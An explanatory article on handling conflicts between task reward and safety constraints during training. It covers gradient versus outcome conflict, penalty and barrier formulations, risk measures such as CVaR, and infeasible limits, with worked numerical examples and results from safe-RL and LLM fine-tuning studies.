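# Handling conflicts between task reward and safety constraints during training

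## What a conflict between reward and safety looks like in training

A conflict between reward and safety arises when a change that makes a system better at its task also makes it more harmful. A delivery robot covers more ground if it cuts close to pedestrians. A language model that becomes better at following instructions may also follow dangerous ones. A lending model can gain accuracy from patterns that raise its error rate for one group of applicants. In each case the engineer wants high task performance but needs to keep a measure of harm under some limit. Training changes the system in thousands of small steps, and any of them may improve one measurement and worsen the other.

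### The training problem

A trainable system is a formula that contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. The symbol θ stands for all of them together. A toy controller may have two parameters; a large language model has billions. Their values fix how the system behaves, so every measure of its behaviour is a function of θ. The reward J_R(θ) measures how well the system does its task. The cost J_C(θ) measures unsafe behaviour, for instance the average number of collisions per trip. The cost limit d is the highest cost the engineer will allow. The problem is then:

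maximise J_R(θ), subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

A setting of θ is feasible if it satisfies the constraint. More reward is always better, but once the cost is below the limit d, reducing it has no further benefit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes this saturation effect as typical of safety requirements.

Engineers look for a good θ with gradients. The gradient of a quantity is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the quantity changes when that parameter rises and the others stay put. Taken as an arrow, the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. A gradient update moves the parameters a short way along it:

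θ_new = θ + α g_R

Here g_R is the gradient of the reward, and the step size α is a small positive number. Repeating the update increases the reward. Many papers instead minimise a loss, which here is the reward with its sign reversed. This update does not involve the cost, so something must be added to keep the cost within its limit.

The constrained Markov decision process is the standard model for systems that act repeatedly, with each action changing the situation in which they act next. At each time step, the system observes a state and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The action yields a reward r and a cost c, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. J_R is the expected sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ..., where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count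 for less. J_C is the same sum over the costs. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this separation of reward and cost with reward shaping, in which the designer adds the safety signal to the reward itself. Beutler and Ross (1985) already kept the two separate in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. They maximised a long-run average reward under a hard limit on a long-run average cost, and proved that the best policy may have to toss a biased coin at every step to choose between two fixed rules. Randomising helps because one rule may stay below the limit while the other exceeds it, and a mixture can meet the limit exactly.

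### An example with two parameters

Suppose a system has only two parameters, x and y, with

- reward −(x − 2)² − (y − 1)²
- cost x
- cost limit 1

The reward is a round hill with its summit at (2, 1), where the reward is 0 and the cost is 2, twice the limit. Only points with x at most 1 are feasible. The limit does not restrict y, so the best feasible point has y at its ideal value of 1 and x as close to 2 as the limit permits. That point is (1, 1), with reward −1 and cost 1. The safety limit therefore lowers the best achievable reward by 1, and no training method can recover the difference without breaking the limit. Plain gradient updates on the reward end up at (2, 1) from almost any starting point.

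### Conflict at one step and conflict in the outcome

In this literature, "conflict" can mean gradient conflict, which is a property of a single update, or outcome conflict, which is a property of the best systems that training could produce.

The test for gradient conflict uses the inner product of the reward gradient g_R and the cost-reducing direction −g_C, where g_C is the gradient of the cost. The inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is positive if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, zero at a right angle and negative beyond it. A negative value means that a small enough step along g_R also raises the cost. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gave the definition that most later work uses, under which two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is below zero. *Balance Reward and Safety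 Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also includes the right angle among the cases that need handling. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for a positive inner product between g_R and g_C, which is the same condition as a negative one between g_R and −g_C.

In the example the cost-reducing direction is (−1, 0) everywhere, and along the line y = 1 the numbers come out as follows.

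| Point | Reward | Cost | Reward direction | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −4 | 0 | (4, 0) | −4 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | (2, 0) | −2 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | −1 | 3 | (−2, 0) | 2 |

At (0, 1) the gradients conflict, but this does not matter yet because the cost is one unit below the limit, and the system should use that unit to gain reward. Fan and colleagues calculate that, to first order, each unit of unused cost allows a gain of ⟨g_R, g_C⟩ / ‖g_C‖² units of reward, where the angle brackets denote the inner product and ‖g_C‖ is the length of the cost gradient. That rate is 4 at (0, 1) and falls to 2 at (1, 1), where the cost reaches the limit and the conflict begins to matter.

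Outcome conflict shows up in the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which gives the best attainable reward at each level of cost. In the example, the curve is −(2 − c)² for a cost c up to 2, so it climbs from −4 at zero cost to 0 at a cost of 2. At the limit of 1 its slope is 2, and loosening the limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the best reward from −1 to −0.81. Spoor and colleagues read the slope as a measure of how restrictive a limit is, because a slightly tighter limit removes a lot of reward where the curve is steep and very little where it is flat. With a limit of 2 or more, the example would have no outcome conflict, since the point of highest reward would be feasible.

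In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to keep its balance and stay clear of a person nearby. The robot can do both after a light push. After a hard push it can't do both, so it gives up its balance and falls away from the person.

### Either conflict can occur without the other

The last row of the table shows outcome conflict without gradient conflict. At (3, 1) the reward direction and the cost-reducing direction are parallel, so an update on the reward alone also lowers the cost. An engineer who monitored only the gradients at the start of this run would see no conflict. But the trade-off curve still slopes, and the conflict appears once x falls below 2.

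In the reverse case, the directions of improvement conflict but the best outcomes do not. Suppose the reward is −x² and the cost is (x + y)², again with a limit of 1. Both reach their best possible value, 0, at (0, 0), so there is no outcome conflict. At (1, −2), however, the reward is −1 and the cost is exactly 1. The reward direction is (−2, 0) and the cost-reducing direction is (2, 2), so their inner product is −4. A short step along the reward direction to (0.9, −2) improves the reward to −0.81 but raises the cost to 1.21, over the limit. A different path avoids this violation by first moving up the y axis to (1, −1.9), which cuts the cost to 0.81 and leaves the reward unchanged.

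Yu and colleagues used a similar picture, with two curved valleys that meet at shared optima. A standard optimiser stalled before reaching one. They blamed the combination of conflicting gradients, one gradient being much larger than the other, and sharp curvature. They wrote that conflict alone does no damage. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, similarly distinguish strongly conflicting objectives, such as fairness and accuracy, from weak conflicts that come only from the local nature of neural-network training.

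In real language models, the safety gradient and the task gradient seem to conflict quite often. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the cosine between the two gradients while they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is, trained the finished model further on new examples. The cosine wavered around zero and was frequently negative, even for harmless mathematics and coding data. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports negative inner products in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, the Llama model solved 84.9% of test problems, but the share of harmful requests it complied with had risen from 1.5% to 7.6%. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed the conflicting part of each update, the model solved 84.7% and complied with none of the harmful requests in the test set. On this measure, preserving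 safety barely reduced task performance, even though the gradients had conflicted.

Safety can also get worse when gradient conflict is low. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples, and compliance with harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Safety fell by a comparable amount whether they chose the examples at random, for high conflict with the safety gradient, or for low conflict. They attribute the damage to curvature. After fine-tuning, refusal behaviour had become about eleven times more sensitive to small parameter changes in part of the model's last layer, compared with 1.2 times for a science question-answering task. An inner product between gradients describes only the slope at the current point. On a curved loss surface, a step at right angles to the slope can still increase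 the safety loss by an amount that grows with the square of the step size, and these increases accumulate over many steps.

Studies of training one network for several tasks at once also suggest that conflict between gradients is a poor predictor of final performance. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the cosine between task gradients with the change in validation accuracy on an image-recognition benchmark and found no strong correlation. Some conflicting gradients even helped, apparently because they kept the network from overfitting its training data. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the conflicting pairs of gradients in each pass over the data and found that the count did not track final performance well either. Neither study involved a safety limit, and overfitting is a smaller worry for a collision count than for test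 accuracy. Still, I would not use the number of conflicting steps to judge how unsafe the finished system will be, because that requires measuring unsafe outcomes, such as collisions, directly.

### Convex, non-convex and stochastic problems

The guarantees a training method can offer depend heavily on whether the problem is convex. A convex problem is like a smooth bowl, where a marble released anywhere on the side rolls to the same lowest level. The straight line between any two feasible points must also stay within the feasible set. The two-parameter example is convex because its hill turned upside down is a bowl and its feasible set is half of a plane. In *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning*, Curtis and Scheinberg (2017) give logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, as a convex case and deep neural networks as a non-convex one.

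In a non-convex problem, a method that always steps downhill can reach a local minimum without any way to tell whether a lower one exists elsewhere. It may also stop at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and that point can be a saddle point rather than a minimum. A constraint adds a further difficulty because the feasible set may consist of disconnected regions, and small feasible steps cannot move between them.

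In a constrained Markov decision process, if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the cost limit, the best feasible policy uses the whole limit. Fan and colleagues prove this by describing a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are then weighted sums of those frequencies, and the set of achievable frequencies is convex. If the best feasible policy left some of the limit unused, blending in a small share of a policy with higher reward and excessive cost would earn more and still be feasible, so the original policy could not have been the best. Reward and cost are generally non-convex in a neural network's parameters θ, however, and the result carries over only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best feasible one.

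Training is stochastic when each gradient is estimated from a random sample of the data. Individual estimates are off, but the errors partly cancel over many steps. Computing exact gradients over a huge dataset would be far too slow, and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes the stochastic gradient method as the core strategy of the field. The noise does extra harm when there is a safety limit, because the rate of violations is also an estimate. Suppose the limit is a collision in 1% of trips and the true rate is 2%. About 36% of the time, a batch of 50 trips will contain no collisions, and the system will look safe even though it collides twice as often as the limit allows.

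### Four ways to handle the conflict

One option is to keep safety out of the update and correct unsafe actions as the system takes them, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues do with a learned filter on their robot. When the update itself has to deal with both reward and cost, there are four main approaches:

- Penalise: subtract the cost, or the excess over the limit, from the reward, multiplied by a penalty weight that the engineer fixes in advance.
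- Adapt the penalty: let training raise the weight while the cost is above the limit and lower it when there is room to spare, which turns the weight into a Lagrange multiplier.
- Change the step's direction: remove the part of the reward update that would raise the cost, or take a cost-reducing step instead whenever the system is over the limit.
- Accept or reject the step: compute a candidate update, test the system that results, and go back to the previous parameters if it fails.

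## Writing the safety requirement as a constraint

Before choosing a training method, the engineer has to decide what the cost J_C measures and what its limit d should be. A method can satisfy the constraint and still produce an unsafe system if J_C measures the wrong thing.

### Preference or requirement

A requirement rules out any system that violates it, however much reward the system earns, while a preference allows a little more of something unwanted if that brings enough extra reward. For a delivery robot, avoiding collisions with pedestrians is a requirement, and a quiet motor is a preference.

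Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that engineers too often treat requirements as preferences by giving them a fixed weight in the training objective. A good weight, they say, takes a lot of work to find and sometimes does not exist. They also argue that constraints improve accountability. An auditor can check whether the finished system meets a stated limit, and anyone who loosens the limit changes a visible number. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. With a penalty, a team that needs equal error rates across groups could accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy and report only the accuracy.

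The case for treating safety as a preference is strongest when nobody can say where the limit should be. Ramirez and colleagues accept this for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem warrants. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier robot simulations in which researchers trained without a constraint, looked at the range of costs that resulted, and picked limits to suit. Limits chosen this way reflect the simulator and have little to do with what is safe. A penalty would also keep rewarding further cuts in cost, which matters when those cuts barely reduce task reward.

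An engineer can test whether a safety limit is a requirement by imagining a finished system that earns far more reward than its rivals but slightly exceeds the limit. The limit is a requirement if the engineer would reject that system however much reward it earned. If the decision would depend on the amount of reward, a penalty describes the problem more accurately.

### How an average can hide unsafe responses

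Let C be the total cost of one episode, such as a robot's trip or a language model's response. The most common constraint, J_C ≤ d, bounds its average:

E[C] ≤ d

Here E is the average over everything random, including the prompts or starting positions. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this form is popular because it matches the reward, which is also an average of sums. Standard algorithms can therefore optimise a weighted combination of the two.

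Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 prompts, and a cost model gives each response a score that is positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is safe. The average score must be at most 0. The assistant answers 950 prompts safely, at −2 each. The other 50 prompts are about medication doses, and it answers them all dangerously, at +20 each. The average is (−1,900 + 1,000) / 1,000 = −0.9, which is within the limit. If further training doubled the number of dangerous answers to 100 but improved the safe answers to −3 each, the average would be −0.7, still within the limit.

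Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They fine-tuned a language model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but training under a requirement on each response reduced the number of unsafe responses.

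They also compared finished models, starting from Llama3.2-3B. Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, lowered it to −6.92, but the same cost model still rated 23% of the responses unsafe, compared with 9% for the per-response method. The per-response method also reached a lower average cost, −12.43, so stronger pressure on cost in general may explain part of the difference. The first experiment is better evidence of compensation because it started from a model that already passed the test on average cost.

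Peng and colleagues propose replacing C with max(C, 0), so that a safe response counts as zero and cannot offset a harmful one. For the assistant, the average of max(C, 0) is 50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1, which is over the limit.

If the constrained quantity is never negative, as with collision counts, safe episodes can't cancel out unsafe ones, but they still lower the average. A robot that completes 98 trips without a collision and has four collisions on each of two trips through a market averages 0.08 per trip, within a limit of 0.1. By Markov's inequality, keeping the average within a limit d means that at most a fraction d/t of trips can have t or more collisions, so here no more than 2.5% of trips could have four or more. There is no such bound when negative values can offset positive ones.

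### Other quantities to bound

The alternatives to the average differ in what they count, and most of them would expose the assistant's dangerous answers.

| Bounded quantity | Constraint | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[C] ≤ d | −0.9 |
| Rate of violations | Pr(a given step or response is unsafe) ≤ p | 5% |
| Tail average | average of C over the worst fraction ε ≤ d | 9 for the worst 10% |
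| Probability of exceeding a limit | Pr(C > d) ≤ δ | 5% for d = 0 |
| Every response | C(x, y) ≤ d for every prompt x and response y | 50 violations |
| Every state | c(s_t) ≤ d at every step t | applies to systems that act over many steps |

**Tail average.** Statisticians call this the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives a form that training can use directly, which in terms of ε is:

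CVaR_ε(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / ε }

The best η is the value at risk, the cost that separates the worst fraction ε from the rest. For the assistant with ε = 10%, it is −2. The dangerous 5% exceed it by 22, so the tail average is −2 + 0.05 × 22 / 0.10 = 9. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) constrains this average to stay below a limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to reward, averaging over the worst fraction of responses.

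A tail average can also hide a dangerous group that is small compared with the tail. If only 5 of the 1,000 answers were dangerous, the worst 100 would average −0.9 and pass. ε therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as d. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses "CVaR" differently, for a limit on E[max(C − d, 0)], the average excess over d. With d = 0, this average is 1 for the assistant, while the tail average is 9.

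In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) treat the mean and the tail average as two ways of weighting the same list of costs, sorted from lowest to highest. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the top end gives the tail average. A medical system could weight the worst outcomes more heavily than a general assistant does. They also propose comparing the new model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model, with the aim that the new model is no worse at any point in the sorted list. But the quantity they use in training adds up only the places where the new model is better, so a high value does not prove that it is nowhere worse.

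**Rate and probability.** In a task with many steps, the rate counts unsafe steps, while the probability constraint counts whole episodes. Suppose a robot makes trips of 100 steps and 1% of its steps are unsafe. It might take one unsafe step on every trip, or it might be unsafe throughout one trip in a hundred. The rate is the same, but the share of trips with a violation is 100% in one case and 1% in the other. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the robot to stay inside a safe set for the entire episode:

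Pr(s_t is safe for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

They note that this is not equivalent to a limit on cumulative cost, although a suitable cumulative limit can imply it. Wachi and colleagues explain that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below δ is therefore sufficient, but it can be far stricter than necessary. If a robot that enters a forbidden zone always spends ten steps there, this limit keeps the probability of entering below δ/10, which is ten times stricter than required.

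Some safety requirements must hold in every state. A car must obey the speed limit on each street, however slowly it drove on the last one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the cost at each state. They warn against adding the violations together and penalising the total with one weight, because the resulting policy tends to be too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in dangerous ones. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total cost of each episode can also become a limit on each step if the system tracks its remaining budget. If the budget is 3 and the total so far is 2, the next step may add at most 1.

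Stricter constraints usually reduce the reward. In a small example from Jiang, Mai and colleagues, a system can take a path with reward 8 and cost 5 or a path with reward 3 and cost 3, and the cost limit is 4. If only the average cost has to meet the limit, the system can take the first path half the time, for an average reward of 5.5. If at most 10% of runs may exceed the limit, the best average reward is 3.5. A limit of 4 on the average cost of the worst 10% of runs allows 3.25, and a limit on every run allows only 3. Limiting the average is reasonable for costs that add up, such as battery use, but a poor choice for injuries, because one person's safe trip does not make up for another person's injury.

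### Yes-or-no costs and a limit of zero

A limit is easier to choose if the cost at each step is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not. Roy and colleagues show that the discounted cost then becomes

J_C = Z × Pr(event at a step), where Z = 1 + γ + γ² + ...

The probability here gives later steps less weight, just as the discounted sum does. Dividing the limit by Z turns it into a permitted rate. With γ = 0.99 and a very long episode, Z is 100, so a limit of 1 on J_C permits the event at 1% of steps. In practice, a plain average over a batch replaces the discounted one. For one simulated character, the requirements could simply be to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

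Yes-or-no costs don't record severity, so a light touch and a crash both count as 1. An engineer can restore the distinction by using two constraints, for instance one that allows any contact on at most 1% of trips and another that allows serious contact on at most 0.01%.

A limit of zero behaves differently from a small positive one. When costs cannot be negative, their average is zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. Limits on the average, the rate, the tail average and every state are then equivalent, whereas with any positive limit they can differ. This does not apply to cost models with negative scores, which is why the assistant could pass with a limit of 0.

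Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses positive cost limits, such as 25 in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark of simulated robots. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that positive limits are suitable for wear or battery use, but that the limit should be zero when any cost means a catastrophe, as it can for robots that work near people.

A limit of zero is hard to work with, however. No system can go below it, so Peng and colleagues point out that strict constraints are likely to fail Slater's condition, an assumption behind many guarantees for multiplier methods. The multiplier can also only rise or stay the same. Wagner and colleagues report that existing methods either keep violating the constraint or become so cautious that they barely perform the task. Zero may also be unattainable. For example, a language model that samples from its full output distribution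 gives every possible response some probability, including the harmful ones. Testing cannot confirm a zero rate either, because an unsafe robot can complete any finite number of trips without a collision by luck. It is often more honest to state a very small positive limit, which a test can support or refute.

### Limits that no system can meet

Sometimes no setting of the parameters satisfies the constraint. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that this is hard to foresee because it depends on the combination of model, data and training algorithm. The most direct check is to ignore the reward and train only to reduce the cost. If the lowest cost reached is 3 and the limit is 2, the constraint probably can't be met. The result is conclusive only if the problem is convex and training solves it accurately. Ramirez and colleagues suggest watching during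 constrained training for a multiplier that never stops growing.

When a constraint applies to every state, the system may start in a state from which a later violation is inevitable. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates such states with emergency braking. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car has not yet hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. The constraint has to exclude such states in advance, and one that checks only one step ahead will miss them.

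Constraints that can each be met alone may be impossible to meet together. An assistant can refuse at least 99% of harmful requests by refusing everything, and it can keep wrongful refusals below 1% by refusing nothing. It can meet both limits only if it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones well enough. Testing each constraint separately would not reveal this conflict, so the check has to try to reduce all the violations at once.

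Training can also fail to satisfy all the constraints at once, even if a solution that satisfies them all exists. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) trained a classifier whose predictions had to stay nearly the same when a person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy settled, each constraint but one was violated in 30–45% of iterations, and at least one constraint was violated in 85%. An engineer who checked each constraint separately would badly overestimate how often the classifier met them all.

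When the limits are incompatible, training can look for the least harmful way to loosen them. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes a method called resilient constrained learning, which adds an allowance u_i to each limit and charges for it. In terms of reward and cost, the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(θ) − (β/2) Σ u_i², subject to J_Ci(θ) ≤ d_i + u_i and u_i ≥ 0

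The earlier two-parameter example required x to be at most 1. If we add a second requirement that x be at least 1.5, no point satisfies both. With β = 10, the best compromise is x ≈ 1.32, which exceeds the first limit by 0.32 and falls short of the second by 0.18. The first violation is larger because the reward is higher at larger x. As β grows, x approaches 1.25, where each limit is violated by 0.25.

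*Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses this kind of relaxation when fine-tuning language models with a constraint on every example, because a single constraint level may be too strict for rare cases. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) penalizes the allowance in proportion to its size rather than its square, which tends to loosen a few constraints and leave the rest intact.

Loosening a limit in exchange for reward turns a requirement back into a preference. Loosening it is reasonable if the original number was a guess. If the limit came from a law or a judgement about injuries, the engineer should instead change the system, collect better data, or restrict where the system operates.

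## Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward

The simplest of the four approaches is to subtract a penalty from the reward, with a weight w that stays the same for the whole run. Researchers use "penalty" for several different formulas, though, and some keep the policy within the limit much more reliably than others.

### Four penalty formulas

| Penalty | Amount subtracted from J_R | Where it applies |
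|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w J_C | at every cost |
| Hinge | w max(J_C − d, 0) | only above the limit |
| Quadratic | (w/2) max(J_C − d, 0)² | only above the limit, and weakly at first |
| Barrier | −(1/τ) log(d − J_C) | below the limit, growing without bound near it |

The weighted sum does not contain the limit d, so two engineers with different limits who chose the same weight would train the same system. The hinge and the quadratic penalty depend only on the excess over the limit. The barrier uses τ instead of a weight, and a larger τ confines the penalty to costs closer to the limit.

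In the earlier two-parameter example, where the cost is x and the limit is 1, the best feasible point has x = 1. The penalties do not affect y. With the weighted sum, training maximises −(x − 2)² − wx, which peaks at x = 2 − w/2. The quadratic penalty gives x = 1 + 2/(2 + w). The hinge penalty gives the same x as the weighted sum for weights up to 2, and x = 1 for larger weights.

| Weight w | x with weighted sum | x with quadratic | x with hinge |
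|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.667 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.333 | 1 |
| 10 | −3 | 1.167 | 1 |

The weighted sum puts the cost exactly at the limit only when the weight is 2. A weight of 4 reduces the cost to 0 and the reward to −4, although a reward of −1 was available within the limit. The quadratic penalty leaves a violation of 2/(2 + w), which is 0.167 at a weight of 10 and falls below 0.01 only when the weight exceeds 198. An engineer could compensate by training with a stricter limit. With a weight of 10, a training limit of 0.8 puts x at exactly 1, but finding that limit takes trial and error or knowledge of the trade-off curve. Optimisation researchers call the hinge penalty exact because it gives the right answer at every weight of at least 2.

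The threshold of 2 is the slope of the trade-off curve at the limit, so going over the limit by 0.01 adds almost 0.02 to the reward. A hinge with a weight of 4 subtracts 0.04 for this, which is more than the violation adds. A quadratic penalty with the same weight subtracts only 0.0002, so the violation still increases the penalized reward.

Penalties that apply below the limit can make a system too cautious. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robots that stay so far inside the limit that they never reach their goal, because the penalty function keeps rewarding them for moving further below it. The paper instead uses a curve whose bonus levels off below the limit. *DisCO* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language models, where the limit is on how far an update moves the model from its previous version. A weighted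 penalty term affects every update and can slow learning, while a squared penalty on the excess has no effect as long as the model is within the limit.

### What convexity guarantees

In a convex problem, the slope of the trade-off curve at the limit is the Lagrange multiplier λ* of the best feasible point. Ramirez and colleagues prove that, if such a multiplier exists, a weighted sum with w = λ* has its optimum at that point. The reward gradient there equals λ* times the cost gradient, because otherwise a small step could raise the reward without raising the cost. The gradients of the two terms in the weighted sum therefore cancel, and in a convex problem a point with zero gradient is a global optimum.

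The result for the hinge builds on this one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof. Write θ* for the best feasible system. If w is at least λ*, then for every θ:

J_R(θ) − w max(J_C(θ) − d, 0) ≤ J_R(θ) − λ*(J_C(θ) − d) ≤ J_R(θ*)

The left inequality holds because the hinge subtracts at least as much as the multiplier term when the cost is over the limit, and subtracts nothing when the multiplier term would add a bonus. The right inequality holds because θ* maximizes the weighted sum. θ* incurs no penalty, so it reaches the upper bound, and no other system can score higher.

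Even in a convex problem, the correct weight may not single out the best policy. In the earlier example from Jiang, Mai and colleagues, one path has reward 8 and cost 5, and another has reward 3 and cost 3. The best policy under an average cost limit of 4 takes each path half the time. With a weight of 2.5, both paths score −4.5, so all mixtures of them tie. Any other weight favours one path outright. A hinge on the average cost selects the even mixture if its weight is above 2.5, but at exactly 2.5, riskier mixtures tie with it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues state that a weight equal to the multiplier is enough, but it isn't in this example. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) correctly requires the weight to be strictly greater than the multiplier.

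### Barriers

A barrier starts to penalize the system before the cost reaches the limit. The plain logarithmic barrier is undefined above the limit, so training has to start from a feasible system. Zhang, Shen and colleagues also point out that the penalty can cause numerical problems as it approaches infinity, and that the solution differs slightly from that of the constrained problem.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the last stretch of the barrier with a straight line. With g = J_C − d, they subtract:

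- −(1/τ) log(−g) if g ≤ −1/τ²
- τg − (1/τ) log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise

The two pieces meet at the same height and with the same slope, τ. If τ is 10, the line begins 0.01 below the limit, and from there the penalty rises by 10 for each unit of cost, as it would for a hinge with a weight of 10. Because the line continues past the limit, training can start from an unsafe system. For m constraints, the gap to the constrained optimum is at most m/τ, plus a term for an exploration bonus that the method adds to the reward. A larger τ therefore sacrifices less reward but makes the penalty change more abruptly near the limit.

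They tested the method on four simulated robots that had to run under a speed limit. IPO, an earlier method with a plain logarithmic barrier, finished 3% to 9% over the cost limit on three of them. The new method finished within the limit on all four, earning more reward than IPO on two and less on the other two. In theory a plain barrier never lets the cost cross the limit, but the theory assumes exact costs and small enough steps, and training has neither. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the straight line, because the new method also includes the exploration bonus.

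### When no weight gives the right answer

Without convexity, a weighted sum can fail at every weight. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this with a single parameter:

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

Here the reward is −cos x and the cost is sin x. Both rise with x, so the best feasible point is where sin x = ε. For ε = 0.5, that point is x = π/6 ≈ 0.52, where the loss cos x is 0.87.

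The weighted sum replaces the constrained problem with minimizing cos x + w sin x. Between 0 and π/2 the graph of this objective is an arch, so its minimum is always at one of the ends, where its value is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. If w is below 1, training should end at π/2, where the cost is 1, twice the limit. If w is above 1, training should end at 0, where the cost is zero but the loss is at its maximum. If w is exactly 1, the ends tie. Setting w to the multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²) or about 0.58, does not help, because it puts the top of the arch at π/6 and so makes the point the engineer wants the worst on the interval.

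The shape of the trade-off curve explains the failure. The best reward at cost s is −√(1 − s²), which gets steeper as s increases. The first half unit of cost gains only 0.13 of reward, and the second gains 0.87, so any weight low enough to make the first half worthwhile makes the second even more so. Optimising a weighted sum means lowering a straight line of slope w onto the trade-off curve until it touches. If the curve sags, as this one does, the line can touch it only at its ends. The curve in the two-parameter example bulges upwards, with a slope that falls steadily from 4 to 0, so the line can touch it at any point, and every cost between 0 and 2 has a weight that selects it.

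An engineer can't easily check for a sag beforehand, because finding the curve near the limit means solving the constrained problem. Multipliers can solve the cosine problem if their updates are suitably damped. Randomising also works if the limit applies only to the average. Using x = 0 in half of all runs and π/2 in the other half gives an average cost of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than the loss of 0.87 from the best single setting. However, half of the runs would have twice the permitted cost, so this doesn't work if each run has to be safe.

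### Whether an exact penalty stays exact in a neural network

Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on violations from their criticism, and one such penalty, the hinge, can solve the cosine problem. With ε = 0.5, the correct point has a loss of 0.87 and no penalty, while x = π/2 has a loss of 0 and a penalty of 0.5w. The correct point is therefore best if the weight is above 1.73, which is three times the multiplier. At a weight of 1, which satisfies the convex rule, x = π/2 still scores better. The proof by Zhang, Shen and colleagues fails here because it assumes that the best feasible point also optimises the weighted sum with w = λ*. They apply the result to neural-network policies, where this assumption is not guaranteed to hold.

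A large enough weight puts the optimum in the right place, but training may not reach it. Suppose the weight is 2 and gradient descent on the cosine problem starts at x = 1.2. Then x rises to π/2 and stays there, where the cost is twice the limit. The cost is almost flat near π/2, so a small step back would increase the loss more than it reduced the penalty. If training starts at a feasible point and takes small steps, it settles at π/6 as intended.

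*Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that prevents training from getting stuck at a point that breaks a constraint. At every such point, the gradient of the total violation must have at least some length δ. If the reward gradient is never longer than L, a penalty weight somewhat above L/δ makes the penalty's gradient longer than the reward's at all of these points, so training can't stop at one. The cosine problem fails the condition because the gradient of sin x is zero at π/2. When the condition holds, training is guaranteed to end close to a feasible point where no small step brings first-order improvement, though a much better feasible system may exist elsewhere.

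The same argument shows why quadratic penalties need such large weights. Their gradient is proportional to the excess, so it shrinks as the system approaches the limit. Yang, Li and colleagues note that keeping the excess within a small tolerance requires a weight inversely proportional to that tolerance.

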